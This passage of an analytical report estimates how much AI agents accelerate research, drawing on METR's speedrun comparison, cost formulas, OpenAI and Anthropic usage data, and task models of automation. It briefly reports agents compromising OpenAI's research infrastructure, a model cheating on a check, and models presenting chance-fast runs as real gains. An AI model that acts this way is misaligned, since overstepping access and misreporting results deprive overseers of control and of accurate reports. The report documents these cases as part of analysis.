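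For AI research, the costs in *TasteVal* give the same ratio of about 3% for Opus 5.5, again on tasks with clear scores. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so forecasters cannot assume that the 3% holds for mathematics or scientific data analysis. They would need to time people on those tasks as well.

### Agents against people in a speed contest

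If AI work always cost 3% as much as human work, a laboratory could buy 33 hours of AI research for the price of one hour of human research. A comparison METR (2026) published in July shows how quickly this ratio can stop holding on a problem that people have already worked on for years.

The task is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. Several of their ideas came from published research, and Muon, a training method invented for the contest, has since spread widely.

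METR first estimated the cost of progress made by people. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. This gave 10 hours per 1%, but the model had underestimated the hours the contributors recalled for the six records, so METR multiplied the model's figures by 1.58, giving about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

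This estimate may be too low because it leaves out the work of the researchers whose papers inspired some of the records, and much of the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas in general. It also leaves out the cost of computing, but the two contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on that for 25 records, or roughly $280 per record.

METR then let six AI models work alone, starting from the March 2026 record. Each had 32 H100 chips, up to five days and a budget of about $10,000 for tokens and experiments. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is METR's term for the spending at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than the person only below that amount.

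| Model | Confirmed speed-up | Agent becomes dearer than a person at |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| GPT-5.2 and one other model | Some | $600 or more |
| GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress during their runs, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The models had only picked out runs that were fast by chance.

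METR repeated the comparison with human costs of $1,000 and $10,000 per 1%. An agent and a person have made equal progress at the expenditure horizon, so each version gives one point on the agent's curve. For Opus 4.8 the points are:

| Spent by the agent | Speed-up | Human cost of the same speed-up, at $2,500 per 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | 0.12% | $300 |
| $3,300 | 1.32% | $3,300 |
| $14,400 | 1.44% | $3,600 |

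The last point lies beyond the planned budget, so METR probably carried the agent's final result forward. Even so, the agent began at less than half the human cost and ended at four times that cost. A single exchange rate between AI spending and human hours would require the same ratio at every level of progress, but the ratio changed tenfold within this run.

METR's explanation is that agents can find only some kinds of improvement, and they find those quickly and then run out, while people keep finding others at a steady rate. A second copy of the same agent would mostly find the same improvements, so a forecaster cannot multiply the gains from the cheap first part of a run by the number of copies.

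Some of the speed-up was also of little use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, leaving speed-ups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster data loading but described most of the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Other changes worked only for the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached that target.

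Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Opus 4.8's first $3,300 of spending matched 22 hours of human work. If the same share held there, tokens cost $330 to $990, or $15 to $45 per hour of human work matched. The agents probably wasted computing time, because they had constant access to the chips, but METR does not expect cheaper experiments to change the largest speed-up much.

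Newer models would probably do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the comparison left out Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All three appear in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers 153 runs of a related contest to improve only the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the target, Opus 5 closed 54% and Opus 4.8 closed 39%. Gains still slowed with time, as the listed scores imply that Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap in one day and took more than a week to close the next 41%. Because these are scores rather than costs, they do not show where Fable 5 becomes more expensive than a person.

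Researchers also rarely leave an agent to work alone for five days. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight working hours speeding up a training script with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot compared the two models with each other, so it cannot show how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

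### When an agent is cheaper than a researcher

The expenditure horizon suits problems where progress is gradual. Many research tasks instead succeed or fail, and for those the question is what a successful result costs. A review of such measures by METR (2026) describes a simple one from Erol and colleagues, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. Someone also has to check each attempt, which gives

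$$\frac{a + c}{p} < W$$

Here $a$ is the cost of an attempt, $c$ is the cost of checking it, $p$ is the chance of success, and $W$ is the cost of having a person do the task, including overheads. The cost crossover is where the two sides are equal.

The left side is the average cost of repeating the task until an attempt passes, assuming each attempt has the same independent chance of passing. The GPT-5 results contradict that assumption, but the same condition holds if a laboratory tries the agent once and gives the task to a person when the agent fails. The average cost is then $a + c + (1-p)W$, which is less than $W$ exactly when $a + c < pW$.

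Suppose a postdoctoral researcher earns $64,000 a year, a new AI company researcher earns $300,000 (the salary behind METR's $150 an hour), and both work 2,000 hours. If benefits and overheads add half again, they cost $48 and $225 an hour. A task that takes either of them eight hours costs $384 at the university and $1,800 at the company. An agent that costs 3% as much as a $120-an-hour engineer needs $29 per attempt. At $40 an hour, Ord's best figure for o3, an attempt would cost $320. With a 50% chance of success, the cost of each successful result is:

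| Cost of an attempt | Time to check it | Checked by postdoc (human cost: $384) | Checked by company researcher (human cost: $1,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $29 | 1 hour | $154 | $508 |
| $29 | 4 hours | $442 | $1,858 |
| $320 | 1 hour | $736 | $1,090 |

The expensive agent saves money for the company but not for the university, which pays lower wages. Where wages are lower, AI has to become cheaper before it replaces the same work, and this affects how much AI science funders can usefully buy.

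With the cheap agent, checking costs more than the attempt in both places, and further falls in token prices make little difference. Even a free agent is worth using only if checking takes less than $p$ times as long as doing the task, a limit of four hours in this example. At $29 an attempt, the limit drops to 3.4 hours for the postdoc and 3.9 hours for the company researcher.

This favours work that a computer can check. If a program can verify a mathematical proof at almost no cost, an agent that costs $29 an attempt and succeeds one time in ten produces a proof for $290 on average. That is still less than the cost of eight hours of a postdoc's time.

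The formula also assumes that the checker catches every failure. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and the chance gains in the speed contest would both have passed a careless check. When later work depends on a result, an undetected error can cost far more than the task. METR notes that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth much more than raising it from 40% to 45%.

### Work without a clear goal or a quick check

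METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, which much research lacks. Its November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Extra chips can replace almost no researchers when models have almost no chance of producing an acceptable result.

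People who know a project well also work faster than the professionals METR hires, who see each task for the first time. A two-hour horizon therefore means about two hours of work by a new employee, and perhaps much less by an experienced one.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between benchmarks and daily work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the best models could complete benchmark tasks of 26.7 hours with 80% reliability in September 2026. This time horizon is 133 times the one for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the one for Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam inferred the benchmark horizon from scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability, and some of the internal requests may have been impossible for anyone, so the true gap could be much smaller. But even a tenfold gap would mean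 that a model with a benchmark horizon of a working week could manage only half a day of ordinary research work.

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. People can't divide a project that way when each result determines the next step, and an early mistake can ruin everything after it. Converting a million hours of short tasks into 500 researcher-years therefore assumes that people or other agents can divide research projects correctly into short tasks and combine the results.

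Some results are also expensive to check. METR points out that developers may not know whether a new training method works on leading models until they have spent millions of dollars on compute. Suppose a full test costs $2 million and half of the methods tested succeed, so each success costs $4 million. An agent that saves the developer $1,800 in wages but lowers the success rate from 50% to 49% adds about $80,000 to the cost of each success.

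## Usage records: how much research work AI agents now do

AI companies have begun to publish records of how much their own researchers use agents. The most detailed come from OpenAI, where agents now run for several times as many hours as people work. Surveys and measurements of progress suggest that these agents add much less research effort than their running time implies.

### OpenAI's records of agent use

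By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June, the agents had run for less total time than the humans had worked. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and infrastructure staff, and its records miss some agent use.

The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the 90th percentile, they used over $7,000. Willison (2026) read OpenAI's chart as showing a median near zero in February and about $150 in June. The median then rose sharply in late July, and Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

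OpenAI published newer figures in November, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises:

| | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per researcher per workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Median agent use per researcher per day | Over $600 | $2,400 |

The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

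A fourfold rise in about two months fits the trend in the earlier data, which Emberson reported for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Growth at that rate must end soon, because 12 more doublings would bring the median researcher's agent use to almost $10 million a day.

Running time grew only 1.8-fold over the same two months, so an hour of running time seems to have become about twice as expensive. Researchers may have switched to more expensive models, or their agents may have processed more tokens per hour. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* quotes an index of token prices that fell from over $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents in early September, so a general rise in prices is unlikely to be the cause.

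OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by phase of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. In January most of the tokens went to writing research and infrastructure code. Every category had grown by August, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total. Researchers also asked each other for less help. Posts in a main technical support channel declined, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because so few people came.

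Researchers also ran more experiments. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the data began in January 2025. Agents may explain only part of this increase, since OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over that period.

Agent use can rise even while a company restricts some of its most important work. On July 20, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The steep rise in agent spending began at about the same time. In August, new security rules cut the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by a further 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to work on other models.

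Agents are also succeeding more often. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four- to eight-hour tasks. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so the rise may just reflect researchers learning what to delegate. In the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

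Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

### Why 3.1 agent-workdays are not 3.1 researchers

Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours each come to 24.8 hours of running time. That is about one agent running day and night for each researcher. An agent that spends eight hours watching a training run counts as much as one that spends eight hours fixing a difficult bug. If five agents try to fix the same bug and four fail, the time of all five counts.

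Running time can also understate the work done, because agents are often faster than people. Suppose an agent spends one hour on a task that would take a person three, and succeeds 46% of the time. Each hour of running time then replaces about 1.4 hours of human work. But if the agent spends three hours watching a training run that a person would have spent five minutes checking, each hour replaces less than two minutes.

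Spending is also a poor measure of how much research work agents do. On benchmark tasks near the limit of their ability, leading models cost about 3% as much as a $120-an-hour engineer, or $3.60 for each hour the work would take a person. At that rate, $2,400 would buy 667 hours of work, giving each OpenAI researcher the equivalent of 83 full-time colleagues. Nothing in OpenAI's reports suggests a gain of that size.

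A question in OpenAI's November survey gives a more believable number. The median respondent, out of 101, said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If they value the two equally, 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, so each person with agents does the work of about 1.67 people, and the agents add about 0.67 researcher-equivalents per person.

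Dividing the October figures by 0.67 gives about 8.5 agent-workdays and $3,600 of inference for each researcher-equivalent. A researcher on $300,000 a year costs about $1,800 a day with overheads, so at list prices the agents would be twice as expensive as the people they replace. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, and the first few hundred dollars of daily use probably achieve more than the last few hundred. The survey question was hypothetical, and managers might expect to give up their least productive colleagues. Still, agents that cost 3% as much as humans on benchmarks may cost about as much as humans in daily research.

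### Surveys and trials

People's estimates of their own productivity gains are unreliable. *wunan's shortform* quotes figures for heavy users of AI at Anthropic, who reported a median gain of 2-fold and a mean of more than 3-fold. wunan suspects the true effect is smaller, because participants in an earlier METR trial overestimated how much AI had helped them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and also concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, criticising its small sample and the framing of its questions.

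That earlier trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 20% longer on tasks between February and June 2025. METR began a larger trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues consider its results unreliable (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured gain too small. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not accurately time people who ran several agents at once.

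METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. Developers might repeat such comparisons with each new model and multiply the gains, but the result would be too large if people work more and more on the tasks where AI helps least.

No published trial compares AI researchers using 2026 agents with similar researchers working without AI. The best evidence on whether faster coding leads to more finished work comes from ordinary software companies. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million records of code changes, tasks and meetings from 718 of these companies to compare those that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. Code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

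Developers seem to notice this too. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI* (2026) reports that the share of developers in Atlassian's yearly survey who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26%. AI tools improved over that year, so the fall may partly reflect a change in who answered or in what people consider normal.

Code output is an especially poor guide to research progress. Anthropic reported that its code output had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. A commenter on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa explains why this is hard to reconcile with the idea that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, even instant coding would let them do only twice as much other work, which would need only twice as much code. For an eightfold rise to be useful if the proportions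 were fixed, they would have had to spend at least seven eighths of their time coding. More likely, people would not have bothered to write much of the new code themselves.

### How much faster AI research is moving

Progress is a better measure than activity, and METR had unusual access to Anthropic's data on it. Over 11 weeks, METR staff examined the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

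*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of this acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so METR could not publish it.

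The equation for research progress converts this pace into researcher-equivalents. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it makes progress 1.72 times as fast. Progress rises with effort to the power $\lambda$, the exponent for duplicated work, so effort must have risen by

$$1.72^{1/\lambda}$$

| $\lambda$ | Total effort, compared with humans alone | Researcher-equivalents added per human |
|---|---|---|
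| 1 | 1.7-fold | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 2.1-fold | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.0-fold | 2.0 |

With METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9, the values in the last column would range from about 0.1 to 5. The central values are well below OpenAI's 5.7 agent-workdays, and the lowest of them is close to the 0.67 implied by its survey. But the comparison is between two companies, and both results could be wrong in the same direction.

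Anthropic also estimates how much of the work its model Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Measured by human working time, the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude gave some of the ratings behind the 26%. If supervision took no time and people did the other 74% at their old speed, Anthropic would finish the same work 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, which could explain a larger gain.

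Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' self-reported gains that, since the launch of coding agents, each additional point on Epoch AI's index of general ability has raised AI research productivity by about 9%. This estimate may be too high for the same reasons as other self-reports. They find that the effect has been growing, but in their model each point would have to add at least 15% for AI progress to speed up without any growth in staff or chips.

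OpenAI's interviews suggest that agents are beginning to supply ideas as well as labour. Researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' poor research judgment.

### Mathematics and other sciences

Mathematics has the clearest public record of research by AI outside the field of AI itself. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an internal model solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, as Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

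At that rate, progress on one problem takes an average of 10.75 attempts. If an attempt cost $1,000 (an assumed figure), a success would cost $10,750, enough to pay a postdoc $48 an hour for 224 hours, or just under six weeks of full-time work. Few postdocs could expect to make progress on an open research problem in that time. But the problems differ greatly, and running the model again on the other 91% might make progress on very few of them.

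Someone also has to check the proofs. About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-verifiable proofs, according to the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs among mathematicians. If an expert needed two days to check each of the roughly 400 others, the work would take one person 800 working days, or more than three years. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others.

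A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters.

AI can also replace months of human work on a single method. In Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, a mathematician describes a competing researcher who used an OpenAI model to work on the Monster group, an enormous algebraic structure. The model developed a more intricate version of an existing algorithm, work that would have taken the mathematician's own team months. The calculation then took 43 hours on a supercomputing cluster, so the result required computing power in addition to what the model used.

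AI use among mathematicians in general has risen quickly. Epoch AI found that 25% of the mathematics preprints posted on arXiv in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledged using a language model, almost as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

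Acknowledgements are a rough measure of AI use. Authors admitted using AI writing tools in only one in 40 papers where it was suspected, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), so the true shares are probably higher. But if mathematicians became more willing to admit using AI between April and August, their use grew less than sixfold.

Greater use of AI agents had not produced visibly richer papers by mid-2026. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) analysed arXiv papers and found no increase since 2022 in figures, tables or theorems per paper, and no fall in errors in mathematical theorems. Output per author had grown, but mostly because papers had more authors. Brand published this in June, so the analysis doesn't cover most of the rise in mathematics.

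The evidence so far suggests that compute produces results most readily in mathematics and in programming tasks with a measurable goal, such as making code run faster. An agent can make thousands of attempts at these problems, and a computer can discard most of the failures. Biologists can use agents to analyse data and write code, but many of their claims need laboratory tests, which extra inference compute does not speed up.

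Research software falls in between, because a program can run without errors and still produce wrong scientific results. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes projects in which agents rewrote scientific programs while people designed the tests. One rewritten program gave plausible results but contained an incorrectly scaled correction factor. In another, a statistical test caught a bug that simpler comparisons missed. With enough chips, a laboratory could run a hundred such rewrites at once, but it would still need scientists who know which tests would expose errors.

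## Economic models of research in which AI does only some of the tasks

Formulas that multiply the number of chips by the work each chip does leave out the work that only people can do. Task models include this work by dividing research into many tasks and letting AI do only some of them. In these models, even unlimited AI labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling, which rises as AI takes over more tasks.

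### The task model and its ceiling

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe production as a large set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing little of another. As machines improve, the tasks left to people take up a growing share of total cost and hold back growth, which economists call the Baumol effect. The paper also notes that growth could explode if AI completely automated both production and research.

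Tadepalli applies this model to AI research, with inference compute in place of machines. Suppose a laboratory has $L$ human researchers and enough compute to supply AI labour $X$, measured in researcher-equivalents. AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which lies between 0 and 1. If the laboratory divides its people and compute in the best possible way, its research effort is

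$$R = \left[\alpha^{1/\sigma} X^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma} L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

This formula applies when everyone works on the tasks that AI cannot do, which is the case as long as $\alpha$ is no greater than $X/(L+X)$. If $\alpha$ is larger, there is too little AI labour to cover all the tasks AI could do, so some people work on those tasks too, and total effort is $L + X$.

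Since $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent on $X$ is negative, and the first term shrinks toward zero as AI labour grows. With unlimited AI labour, only the human term is left:

$$R_{\max} = \left[(1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma} L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)} = L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, and AI can do half of the tasks, both weights, $\alpha^{1/\sigma}$ and $(1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}$, are 0.321. With ten times as much AI labour as human labour, the first term is $0.321 \times 10^{-0.64} = 0.074$. Adding the human term gives 0.395, and raising that to the power $-1.56$ gives about 4.3, so the laboratory has 11 times its original labour but only about 4.3 times its original research effort.

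| Substitution and automated share | AI labour of $10L$ | AI labour of $100L$ | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.61$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | $4.3L$ | $5.5L$ | $5.9L$ |
| $\sigma = 0$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | $2L$ | $2L$ | $2L$ |
| $\sigma = 0.61$, $\alpha = 0.9$ | $11L$ | $68L$ | $366L$ |
| $\sigma = 0$, $\alpha = 0.9$ | $10L$ | $10L$ | $10L$ |

When $\sigma$ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, so the only gain comes from moving people to the tasks AI can't do. If AI does half of the tasks, twice as many people can work on each of the others. When $\sigma$ is 0.61, the laboratory can also partly make up for scarce human work by doing far more of the automated tasks, for example by running many analyses before a scientist chooses an experiment. This multiplies the ceiling by another 2.96, raising it from 2 to 5.9.

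Once AI labour is plentiful, automating a larger share of tasks raises effort much more than adding AI labour does. With half of the tasks automated ($\alpha = 0.5$), increasing AI labour from $10L$ to $100L$ raises effort by little more than a quarter. With AI labour at $100L$, increasing the automated share from half to nine tenths raises effort more than twelvefold.

Nobody has measured $\sigma$ for AI and human researchers. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the whole economy. GATE allows values from 0.17 to 0.83. With half of the tasks automated, the ceiling is $2.7L$ if $\sigma$ is 0.3 and $59L$ if it is 0.83. The 5.9 figure is therefore only an illustration, although any $\sigma$ below 1 gives some ceiling.

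### Weak links in the wider economy

Economists call tasks that hold back the total "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculated how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

$$\frac{\text{new output}}{\text{old output}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here $s$ is the share of total cost that went to those tasks. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so with $\sigma = 0.5$, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all the cognitive work people do accounts for about a third. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by 50% with $\sigma = 0.5$, and by less than 20% with their preferred value of 0.3.

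These gains are much smaller than Tadepalli's partly because people displaced by machines do not move to other tasks. *GATE* covers both extremes, in which displaced workers either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce for good. In research with half of the tasks automated and $\sigma = 0.61$, the ceiling is $5.9L$ if everyone moves and about $3L$ if nobody does. A real laboratory would fall in between, since a good programmer may be bad at designing experiments.

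Jones and Tonetti also simulated economies in which automation speeds up research, and research speeds up automation. When automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. When machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives an example from research. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

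### Estimating the automated share from time horizons

To use the model, a forecaster needs to know what share of research AI can do and how fast that share is rising. Tadepalli estimates this from METR's time horizons, assuming that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The estimate weights tasks by the hours they take people, so the automated share is the fraction of research hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon.

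Tadepalli fitted a curve to 96 of METR's tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Above four hours, the share of work in tasks longer than $h$ falls in proportion to $h^{-k}$, where $k$ is about 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates 60% of the remaining human work, since $2^{-1.31}$ is about 0.40. But only 15 of the tasks were longer than four hours, and a fit that starts at one hour gives a $k$ of 0.52, so each doubling would automate only 30%.

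The main question in the paper is whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in chips or human staff, which Tadepalli calls a software intelligence explosion. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so AI has to add to research effort faster than the difficulty grows. Tadepalli derives two conditions, both of which must hold:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1$$

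The efficiency returns, $r_E$, compare the growth of inference efficiency, $g_\nu$, with the growth of research effort, $g_R$. The capability returns, $r_C$, compare the growth of the ceiling with $g_R$. Time horizons grow at rate $g_h$, and a share $s$ of that growth (here 46%) comes from better software rather than more training compute.

In log points a year, efficiency grew by about 0.92, research staff by 0.86 and time horizons by 1.93. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values:

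| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49% is the share of simulations that meet both conditions, which Tadepalli warns is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates. Cunningham and colleagues have their own version of the threshold, and the feedback they estimated from engineers' self-reports falls short of it.

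### Why efficiency is the tighter condition

When the number of chips is fixed, a more capable model can do more kinds of task but does not supply more AI labour. Suppose a laboratory has AI labour of $10L$ and AI can do 90% of the tasks. Its research effort is about $11L$, almost all the labour it has. If a better model raises the automated share to 99%, effort stays at $11L$, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. A tenfold improvement in efficiency has the same effect as adding AI researchers, and raises effort to $68L$ if the share stays at 90%.

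By Tadepalli's central estimates, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling. It also raises the ceiling about 11-fold. Returns on efficiency were lower than returns on the ceiling in 80% of simulations.

Small changes in the inputs can move the efficiency returns above or below 1. One of the four estimates behind the 0.92 is only 0.09 log points a year, because it counts only improvements that help at every scale of computing. If Tadepalli had left it out and split its weight between the other two training-based estimates, the returns would have been about 1.24 instead of 1.07. OpenAI's faster pretraining progress in 2026 came after all four estimates and might raise the figure further if it also lowered running costs.

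The model leaves out experimental compute, and including it could reverse the result. If research effort included experimental compute as well as staff, it would have grown by about 1.15 log points a year instead of 0.86. The efficiency returns would then be 0.80, too low for progress to keep speeding up.

People who follow AI research closely disagree about how much experiments hold back progress. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood reads this as a roughly 40-fold speed-up of research labour, and guesses that about 5-fold would be enough. If progress rises with labour raised to some power, the two estimates imply exponents of 0.19 and 0.43, both well below the 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for research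 effort as a whole.

Tadepalli's result also depends on holding the number of chips fixed. AI labour can also grow by adding chips, so efficiency is less of a limit than in the model. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency grows at 0.92 log points a year, AI labour grows about sixfold a year. At Tadepalli's central values, the ceiling rises much faster than AI labour, by several hundredfold a year. But with $k$ at 0.52 and $\sigma$ at 0, the ceiling rises only 2.7-fold a year, so human tasks would soon become the limit no matter how many chips companies bought.

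### How much of AI research is automated

A several-hundredfold yearly rise in the ceiling suggests that benchmark tasks make the human share shrink too fast. The level of automation these tasks imply also looks wrong. In Tadepalli's data, tasks longer than four hours take up 74% of the working time. Kinniment and colleagues estimate the horizon of GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours. If the fitted curve holds that far, only 3.6% of research work would still need people. The longest task anyone completed under timed conditions took 18.5 hours, so the calculation extrapolates well beyond the data. Tadepalli uses only the growth rate, which would still be right if the level were wrong by a constant factor.

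Anthropic has a more direct measure, reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Favaro and Wright sorted the company's work on model development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli could not use the catalogue because Favaro and Wright published only overall shares, not the list of tasks or their individual ratings.

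The overall shares are still useful as a check. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work. With $\alpha = 0.26$, the ceiling is $1.35L$ if $\sigma$ is 0 and $2.2L$ if $\sigma$ is 0.61. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October implies a 1.7-fold gain in effort if researchers never duplicate each other's work, and a 2.1-fold gain if $\lambda$ is 0.75. Both gains are above the lower ceiling and below the higher one. This is evidence that research tasks are not needed in fixed proportions, but it is weak because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead and the two measurements are two months apart.

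Anthropic's figures also suggest slower automation than Tadepalli assumes. The share of work led by people fell from over 99% in February to 74% in August, a decline of about 0.6 log points a year, compared with the 2.5 implied by Tadepalli's central values. Using 0.6 in the formula lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 0.8 and makes capability the tighter condition. The figures cover only six months, however, and the decline may speed up as models become able to do the tasks on which people spend most of their time.

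Naam reports a similar discrepancy at OpenAI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that agents could complete there grew much more slowly than benchmark trends predicted. If task horizons doubled every 15 months instead of every 131 days, and Tadepalli's other inputs stayed the same, the capability returns would drop below 1.

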